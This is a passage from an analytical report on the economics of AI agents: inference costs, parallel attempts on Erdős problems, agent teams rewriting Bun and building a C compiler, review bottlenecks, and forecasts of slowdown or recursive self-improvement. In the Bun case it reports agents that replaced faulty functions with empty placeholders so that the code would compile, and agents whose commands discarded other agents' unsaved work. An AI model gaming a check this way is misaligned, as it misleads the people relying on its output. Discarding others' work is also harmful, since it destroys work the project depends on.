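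| Li and Bye | Memory shipped worldwide, 2025–2027 | Leading models of 2026 | 33–171 million agents |
| Li and Bye | Same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion agents |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) projects growth in the number of agents by multiplying the growth of inference efficiency by the growth of the computing power available for inference. The efficiency rate has to exclude hardware improvements, because the growth in computing power already includes them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4x a year as companies install more and better chips. Multiplying this by the 3.2x algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from open-weight prices gives about 11 times as many agents of a given quality each year. Using the 13x fall in cost instead would give 44 times as many, but it would count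 better chips twice and include cuts in profit margins, which don't add computing power.

### Reported use

Far fewer agents are known to be running than these capacities would allow. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running simultaneously. With the token use assumed earlier, they would cost about $205,000 an hour at Fable 5.1's list prices, or $1.8 billion a year, though Anthropic pays only the cost of serving them. They would need 7,500 chips at 4 agents per chip, or 600 chips at 50 agents per chip.

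Tom's Hardware reports that agents on OpenRouter used a seven-day average of 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. If these are daily figures, the agents' usage is equivalent to about 117,000 agents running nonstop at 2.6 million tokens an hour each. If they are weekly totals, it is equivalent to about 17,000 agents. OpenRouter handles only part of the market and infers from usage patterns whether a customer is a person or an agent.

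Neither figure is close to 33 million, the low end of Li and Bye's range, although their estimate includes chips that have not yet shipped. They also assume that all the chips run agents, while in practice chips are also used to train models, answer chat messages and produce search summaries.

### When price stops being a guide

The budget formula works for a single customer, whose orders are too small to affect the price, but not for all customers at once. At list prices, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 17 million Fable agents or 1.3 billion Luna agents, but we can't tell from those prices whether enough chips exist to run them.

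A large developer can add computing power faster than the world does by taking a larger share from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they can still do this. Once they hold most of it, their growth depends on how many chips manufacturers can produce, as Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis.

Manufacturers cannot raise production quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, so little was left to divert from other products. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

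With supply fixed, higher demand raises prices or forces providers to ration. Some of the rationing in 2026 did not appear in list prices. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

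### Token demand and chip supply

Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips could serve 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second. In May 2026, it compared this range with several rough measures of demand. Google processed 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services, of which perhaps 130 million were output. An outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. The chips could have met all of this demand with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium inputs.

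Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at the largest technology companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, about 14 million engineers worldwide would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could not serve the upper end of that range if each request included 128,000 tokens of input.

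Both measures of total use had grown about 10x a year, while capacity at a fixed model size grew 3.4x a year. If those rates continued, demand would overtake capacity, which started at 6 billion tokens per second with medium-length input. That would take less than five months if demand started at 4 billion tokens per second, or a little over three years if it started at 200 million.

The comparison is less precise than the growth rates make it look, because total token counts combine large and small models. The same chips can produce more tokens with smaller models, so if customers move to them, token use can grow faster for a long time than the capacity to run models of a fixed size. Epoch AI thinks this shift may have made the rapid growth so far possible.

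Capacity for running agents has also grown faster than Epoch AI's 3.4x rate. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents with long contexts grew 4.6x between mid-2025 and mid-2026, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit arithmetic. The main reason was Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI expects growth to slow because it models the next generation as having only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity per chip.

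### Cheaper tokens, more tokens

Falling prices also increase demand. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that paid token use on OpenRouter rose 25-fold in a year and doubled in the last month of that period. Most of the growth seems to come from cheap models. The most used model was GPT-5.6 Luna, with close to 12 trillion tokens in a month, while Fable 5 produced only a few billion output tokens.

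On OpenRouter, agents used 14 times as many tokens in August 2026 as in February, while people used 2.8 times as many. These counts overstate the growth in spending, because cached tokens, which cost less, account for nearly all of the agents' gain relative to people.

Spending has still risen quickly. Li and Bye estimate that revenue at the leading developers has recently grown about fivefold a year. The number of tokens has grown tenfold a year, which suggests that average revenue per token has roughly halved each year, though the two growth rates cover different companies.

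Li and Bye also estimate that if agents filled all the hardware and 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. If the leading developers' revenue continued to grow fivefold, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To keep the chips in use, either demand would have to grow faster than it has so far or prices would have to fall.

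Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He points out that companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on data centres and that the shortage of early 2026 came from a sudden rise in demand in one field, software development. The price cuts of the following summer fit his view better than Epoch AI's prediction that prices for the best models would rise. But software is a small part of the work agents might eventually do, so a similar rise in demand in another field could bring the shortage back.

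## What do many parallel agents achieve that one cannot?

A buyer who can afford a hundred agents can set them all to the same problem in the hope that at least one succeeds, split a single project among them, or give them a hundred unrelated jobs. Lower prices help in all three cases, but how much they help depends on what stops one agent from doing the work alone.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

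If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time. Making 45 attempts costs $9 and gives a 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%, chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at $10 per attempt costs slightly more. Running the cheap attempts one after another and stopping at the first success would lower the average cost to $3.60. Running them all at once costs the full $9 but takes no longer than a single attempt.

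The buyer still has to find the right answer among the 45 attempts, of which only two or three are correct on average. This costs almost nothing if software can check the attempts, but a person who earns $120 an hour and needs five minutes per attempt would increase the cost by up to $450.

The check also has to be very accurate. If it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, the 45 attempts produce about 2.3 correct answers and 2.1 wrong ones that pass. Almost half of the accepted answers are therefore wrong. With the same check, only about one in 180 accepted answers from the $10 model would be wrong, because that model gives so few wrong answers.

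### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. An early large test of repeated attempts shows that this is far from true. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek coding model attempt the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times each. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43%.

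If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, five attempts per problem would have been enough to solve 58% of them. It needed 250 attempts to solve 56% because its chances varied so much from one problem to the next, and it never solved the remaining 44%.

Brown and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of attempts often raises the share of problems solved by a similar amount. Here the average gain was about 17 percentage points. If that pattern continued, a 13-fold fall in price would add about 19 points on a fixed budget, because the same money would buy 13 times as many attempts.

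Parallel attempts all fail when the model lacks an idea the problem requires or misreads the question the same way each time. More attempts will not help if its success rate on a problem is zero, as it seemed to be for GPT-5 on about a third of METR's tasks close to its time horizon.

### What more money bought on the Erdős problems

A more recent experiment tested repeated attempts on unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Software then checks every step, which gives repeated attempts the reliable check they need.

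In the benchmark run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then ran Astra again on most of the problems, often with larger budgets and different agent setups. These are the results of all Astra's attempts, including the benchmark run:

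| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the results of the extra attempts are not a benchmark score, because those attempts followed no fixed protocol. They still give a rough idea of what additional solutions cost. The benchmark run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together solved five for over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each.

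The returns probably fell even faster than that. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's spending using the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 in that run, but the result did not count because the attempt actually cost $405, which was over the limit. By this reckoning, the first run cost about $37,000 and solved three problems, and more than $180,000 of further spending solved only two more.

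Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or 7%. If every attempt had had a 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of the 61 problems at least once. Instead, it solved two problems every time, three sometimes (problems 1, 548 and 571) and 56 never. Repeated attempts and larger budgets made a difference only on the three it sometimes solved.

Using a better model made more difference than making cheap attempts. Astra once solved problem 74 for $47, while each of the other four models failed with a $300 budget. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, but a lower price doesn't help if an attempt has almost no chance of success. One attempt per problem cannot prove that the chance was zero, and Sol might have found a solution with a few more tries, but four models made 272 attempts between them without solving anything.

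Parallel attempts can save time even when a single agent would succeed. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, with an average of 11. If the six attempts had started together and stopped when the first one finished, the answer would have arrived after 5 hours. At each attempt's rate of spending, the six together would have cost about $430, compared with $159 for an average single attempt. The other five agents would have added nothing to the result except perhaps some variety, since the six solutions contain three distinct arguments.

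The reliable check makes each attempt more expensive, because an agent has to find a proof and then write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Some of the failed attempts may therefore have had the right mathematical approach.

Epoch AI's benchmark tracker, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many were solved in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. This could reflect a stronger model, heavier spending or both, and telling them apart would require knowing how many attempts failed and what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

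### Dividing one project

Two software projects from 2026 show what a team of agents can build. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May, its creator used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). In the other project, a team of agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*).

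| | Bun in Rust | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | about 64 at peak | 16 |
| Time | 11 days | 2 weeks |
| Cost at list prices | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Human input | one engineer, monitoring and correcting the process | one researcher, mostly designing tests |
| Result | about 1 million lines of code, passing all existing tests | 100,000 lines of code, able to compile Linux |

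Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. At $120 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, they would have cost $720,000. The agents were about four times cheaper and more than 30 times faster. One agent working at the same pace could have needed up to two years, so the speed came from running many at once. The comparison leaves out the engineer's own time and the cleanup afterwards. Sumner also says the team would never have spent a year on the translation and would have gone on fixing bugs in the old code, so the saving is hypothetical.

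The project suited parallel work unusually well. Bun consisted of 1,448 Zig files, and agents could translate most of them separately. The first attempt to compile the translated code produced about 16,000 errors, which software could sort and assign to agents. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that worked with either version. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were therefore working on 16 pieces at a time.

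The agents still got in each other's way. Within minutes of starting, some of them ran commands that hid or discarded the others' unsaved work, and Sumner had to ban those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. Two AI reviewers checked each change and the finished version passed every test, yet it contained 19 known new faults. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

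In the C compiler project, extra agents stopped helping when the work could not be divided. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one, and lock files stopped two agents from choosing the same task. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team achieved no more than one agent would have.

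Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. His test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. The agents could work in parallel again because a person had found a way to divide the problem.

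More agents would not have fixed the compiler's remaining faults. The programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, and new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The compiler built by the previous model, Opus 4.5, passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Willison summarises a review in which Chris Lattner, who created several well-known compilers, compared the Opus 4.6 compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

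Both authors work for Anthropic, which sells the models, and neither gave the same project to a single agent. Failed projects are also less likely to get a public write-up. The two cases show that a team of agents can finish a large project that divides well and has good tests, but they don't show how often this works.

Falling prices help mainly by making such projects affordable. Cached input accounted for about $72,000 of the bill for Bun. At the cached-input price that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1 in September, the total bill for the same tokens would have been about $111,000.

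### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison that the two projects lack. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three developers and giving every arrangement the same tools and amount of computation. In one kind of team the agents worked independently, in another they reported to a coordinator, in a third they messaged each other directly, and in the fourth they reported to a coordinator and also messaged each other.

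The results varied by task. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, a team whose agents exchanged messages scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

A single agent has the whole history of the task in its context. Team members each have only part of it and must share that part through summaries, which use tokens and lose detail. Mistakes also spread, and Kim and colleagues found that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked results before combining them.

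Adding agents tended to lower the score on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this holds for newer models, the tasks worth giving to a team will become harder as single agents improve. Bun and the C compiler fit this pattern, since both were far too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time. But the statistical model behind these findings accounts for only 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is approximate. The model is better at ranking the arrangements of agents, and it correctly predicted the best one in 87% of new cases.

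Tests that give every arrangement of agents the same computation show how best to use a fixed budget, but not what a larger budget could achieve. Splitting a fixed budget leaves each member of a team with fewer tokens. If tokens are cheap, a buyer could avoid this loss by giving each member as many as a single agent gets, but the team would still lose something by having its information divided among its members.

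Coordination also takes up more of the budget as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents building web applications and found that the number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. A team of 16 therefore costs more than twice as much as a team of eight. Eight isn't a general limit, though. Bun's team was eight times as large, but its agents worked on separate files and needed little coordination.

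### Steps that must follow one another

Even a team with no coordination costs can only speed up the part of a project that divides. Let s be the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If n agents share the rest equally, the project finishes faster than with one agent by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists originally applied to parallel processors, describes how the sequential part of a task limits the speedup from adding agents. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 64 agents finish about 9 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents only 10 times as fast. Cheaper tokens make it affordable to run more agents but don't change how much of the work is sequential.

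The Bun project had several stages that could not overlap much. The agents had to write the code before they could compile it, and compile it before they could run any tests. The hardware also caused delays, for example when one slow search command froze the shared disk for minutes.

Sequential work gets faster only if each agent works faster, either because the model needs fewer steps or because the provider serves its tokens more quickly. Extra speed is expensive beyond a certain point, as the previous section's estimates for the GB200 rack showed.

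### Separate jobs and human review

Separate jobs avoid most of these problems. The agents don't need to coordinate, no job waits for another, and a tenfold fall in the cost per job lets the same budget pay for ten times as many. The results still need checking, often by people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

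Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month to 44. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and attribute a rise of about 1.5x to the tools. They are less sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using them.

Review did not keep up:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, whole company | 1 | 3.1 |
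| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first three rows are relative to early 2025. Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so the number of these approvals grew with the total. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

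The shift to automated review caused no obvious harm. The company reversed no larger a share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. point out that these measures miss problems that emerge more slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may gain less.

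Cheaper tokens would not have solved the problem, probably because human review costs about as much as the tokens do. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer, or about $19 per pull request. At $120 an hour, a ten-minute human review costs $20. Even if the tokens were free, a change with a careful human review would still cost about half as much as before.

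Review time also limits how many agents one person can supervise. If an agent takes an hour to produce a change and a person takes ten minutes to review it, that person can keep up with six agents. If the agents become twice as fast, the number falls to three.

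## What do cost measures contribute to debates about the pace of AI?

People also use cost figures to forecast the field as a whole, arguing that progress will soon slow, that AI research will start to speed itself up, or that any new capability will soon be available to everyone.

### Will progress slow when budgets stop growing?

Toby Ord's case for a slowdown has four premises:

1. Much of AI's recent progress came from using more computation.
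2. The growth of pre-training has stalled, and reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers.
3. Customers pay for longer answers at every use, so further gains of this kind need ever larger budgets.
4. Budgets cannot keep growing fast enough.

Ord concludes that extra computation will add less to progress than it has so far, and makes most of the case in *How well does RL scale?* (2025). In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026.

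How much a limit on budgets would slow AI progress depends on how much progress is possible on a constant budget. Efficiency improves every year, so a limit would remove only the part of progress that comes from spending more.

The earlier calculation for a buyer on a fixed budget shows roughly how large that part is for customers. If the cost of achieving the record score rises 3x a year, the best score within the budget improves about 60% as fast as the record. If that cost isn't rising, as in the summer of 2026, the fixed budget makes no difference.

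Developers' budgets matter too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from Epoch AI's data that its Capabilities Index rises 4.5 points each time training computation doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount, and that efficiency triples each year.

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows 5x a year. If developers stopped raising their spending, it could grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates has risen about 49% a year since 2023.

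| | Growth at current trends | Index points a year | Growth at constant spending | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 5x | 10.5 | 1.49x | 2.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 7.1 | 3x | 7.1 |
| Total | | 17.6 | | 9.7 |

The first total is higher than the actual 14 points a year, so the ratio between the totals is more useful than either figure. That ratio suggests that progress would continue at about 55% of its current speed. The slowdown could be larger, because developers find better methods partly through experiments, which also need computing power.

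Ord is therefore right that progress would slow noticeably if budgets stopped growing, though it would be far from halting. It is harder to say when budgets will reach their limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Two more years of 4x growth would take that to about $640 billion.

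The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, which implies that spending on them grows about 1.7x a year after allowing for better performance per dollar. Fortune (2026) puts the capital going into AI at roughly 2% of GDP a year. At 1.7x a year, that share would exceed 9% after three years if GDP stayed the same. These figures make it hard to believe the current growth can last into the 2030s, but they don't point to 2027 in particular.

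### What would settle the slowdown debate

Critics of Ord make two replies. Jean-Stanislas Denain argues in an article for Epoch AI that the cost of a given capability falls 5x to 10x a year, but Ord could accept this and still expect the record to slow. Redwood Research addresses Ord's conclusion more directly. It suspects that most of the gains in 2025 came without a rise in AI costs relative to human costs, but this is a judgement, which it illustrates with invented data.

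Even if Redwood is right, its argument concerns only what customers pay for each task. Developers could still be spending several times more on training every year, so the worry about their budgets would remain.

Redwood also says that if progress did come from unsustainable spending, each new model would mainly help customers willing to pay a larger fraction of the human cost. As an example of poor but still useful returns, Redwood imagines agents that need 8x more computation to double their time horizon. A person's cost only doubles when a task becomes twice as long, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost would rise fourfold with each doubling. Agents that started at 1/32 of the human cost would cost as much as people after two and a half doublings.

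| What to measure | Result that would favour a slowdown | Result that would favour continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI cost relative to human cost, at each new model's own time horizon | Rises from model to model | Stays level or falls |
| Time horizon under a fixed spending cap | Doubles much more slowly than every three months | Keeps its pace |
| Cost of the top score on an unchanged benchmark | Rises several-fold a year | Stays level or falls |
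| Capabilities Index after developers' spending slows | Rises well below 14 points a year | Stays near 14 points |
| Quality of work that software cannot score | Falls behind benchmark scores | Improves along with them |

The record score alone can't settle the question. In the same thread, Ord says METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending, since a benchmark that ignores cost would barely show the problem. He adds that reinforcement learning works only for abilities that developers can reward automatically and care enough about, so benchmarks may make progress look broader than it is. In early November 2026 the Capabilities Index was still rising at 14 points a year, as both sides had expected for 2026.

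### Can AI research speed itself up?

The second debate is about the opposite possibility, that AI progress will accelerate because AI systems do the research. The argument has three premises:

1. AI agents can do research that makes AI more efficient.
2. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more agents or better ones.
3. The extra agents find new improvements faster than improvements become harder to find.

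If all three are true, progress speeds up even when developers add no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cost measures bear on the second premise. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American developer will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Part of that growth would come from buying chips, and the argument has to exclude that part. The relevant rate is therefore the gain in efficiency on fixed hardware, such as the 3.2x a year that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from open-weight prices, rather than the 13x fall in the cost of a benchmark score.

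The condition for acceleration comes from a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of efficiency and R is the amount of research effort, then

rate of improvement in A = R^λ · A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ · A^(−β).

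Now suppose AI agents do all the research and their number rises in proportion to efficiency. With suitable units, R equals A, and the growth rate becomes

A^(λ−β).

It rises with A only if λ/β, the return to research, is greater than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research (λ/β) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
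|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the return would have to fall at some point.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar ratio, which it calls a reproduction number. The ratio compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. A developer could pass that threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid below it. Developers were also adding staff and chips very quickly in the years when cost fell 13x annually, so that fall is not by itself evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

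### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues allow for agents that become more capable as well as more numerous, and for people who still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1.

They estimate the return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is the 6.5 points from the slowdown calculation. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5).

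The best available figure for the second quantity is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that engineering tasks are only part of research.

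With 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. According to the same equations, efficiency would still eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without the feedback loop. But this growth would depend on developers continuing to add people and chips.

The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5x a year for large-scale pre-training to 10x a year for the whole training process. The next table keeps their other assumptions and adds the 6x estimate by Ho and colleagues.

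| Annual gain in efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7.3% |

At 10x a year, the estimate of 9% per point would exceed the threshold. But research effort may have started to grow faster than 3x a year, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

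An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If researchers' productivity rose by a factor of only 1.2 over the first eight points and 3.3 over the next eight, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the gain over the second half would be 15% per point, almost exactly the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing.

Spending is another way to estimate it. A developer that divides its research budget well will spend more on AI agents as they become more useful, so the share of the budget that goes to agents indicates how much the research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more agents. To reach the 15% threshold, agents would have to account for at least half of the research budget, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would not be enough.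 With the 10x rate of algorithmic progress, a quarter to a half of the budget would be enough.

Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. At that rate, the spending would be about $150,000 over a working year, but OpenAI's research budget also includes salaries and a lot of computing for experiments.

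In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe its calibration as very loose. They list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they find none of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Forecasts also differ widely, partly because they are about different events. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computation (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if such a system is built, progress would not necessarily accelerate, because the return to research could still be below 1 under full automation.

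### Experiments need chips too

The most important objection to the feedback argument is that research takes computing power as well as labour. Before a model's final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides evidence of this from the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs.

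If chips for experiments are scarce, additional AI researchers have to wait for them. They also take up chips themselves. Suppose research effort depends on labour N and experiments E as follows:

R = N^(1/3) · E^(2/3).

The exponent of one third matches an estimate, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If E is fixed and N rises in proportion to efficiency, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 26%. The return to research would then have to exceed 3 instead of 1, and no value in the previous table is that high. If labour and experiments could not replace each other at all, extra agents would eventually add nothing.

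This objection is much weaker if better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, because the same chips could then run more experiments and E would rise along with N. It is stronger if the benefits of new methods appear only in very large training runs, as the earlier evidence on algorithmic progress suggests for some of the most important ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, with inconclusive results. In one case, METR's NanoGPT test, experiments rather than tokens made up most of the agents' costs.

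AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the computation, and AI researchers cut the computation one of them needs by a factor of ten. Total computation falls by 45%, a gain of 1.8x, and further work on that process can't raise the gain above 2x. Some components also have natural limits. For instance, software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth.

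Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach, and more robots of the same height cannot reach the rest. A taller robot can reach more fruit, just as a better model can produce another burst of progress. This would explain why METR's agents found small improvements to NanoGPT and then gained little from further spending.

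Expensive reasoning could delay the start of the feedback. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, if the best models have to produce long answers, developers can run fewer copies of each new model and the first human-level system will cost more. Developers would then have to wait for that level of capability to become cheaper before they could run a large workforce of AI researchers.

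Revenue can also create a feedback loop, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Those chips remove the shortage of computing for experiments, but only as fast as companies can sell AI services and build data centres.

### How soon can others obtain a new capability?

The third debate is about how long the first developer of a capability remains the only one to have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show that cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which also benefits those who spend the most.

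Their example of the access effect is a program that labels photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4x a year.

An invented example shows both effects. A leading developer spends $1 billion on training and reaches a new capability. The cost of reaching it then falls 7.8x a year for every developer (6x from better methods and 1.3x from better chips).

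| | Training budget | Reaches the capability after |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $1 billion | – |
| Smaller company | $50 million | 18 months |
| Research group | $1 million | 3 years and 4 months |

By the time the research group reaches that level, $1 billion buys a thousand times as much effective training as it did at the start. The leader therefore has a much better model, and the smaller company is still 18 months behind the leader.

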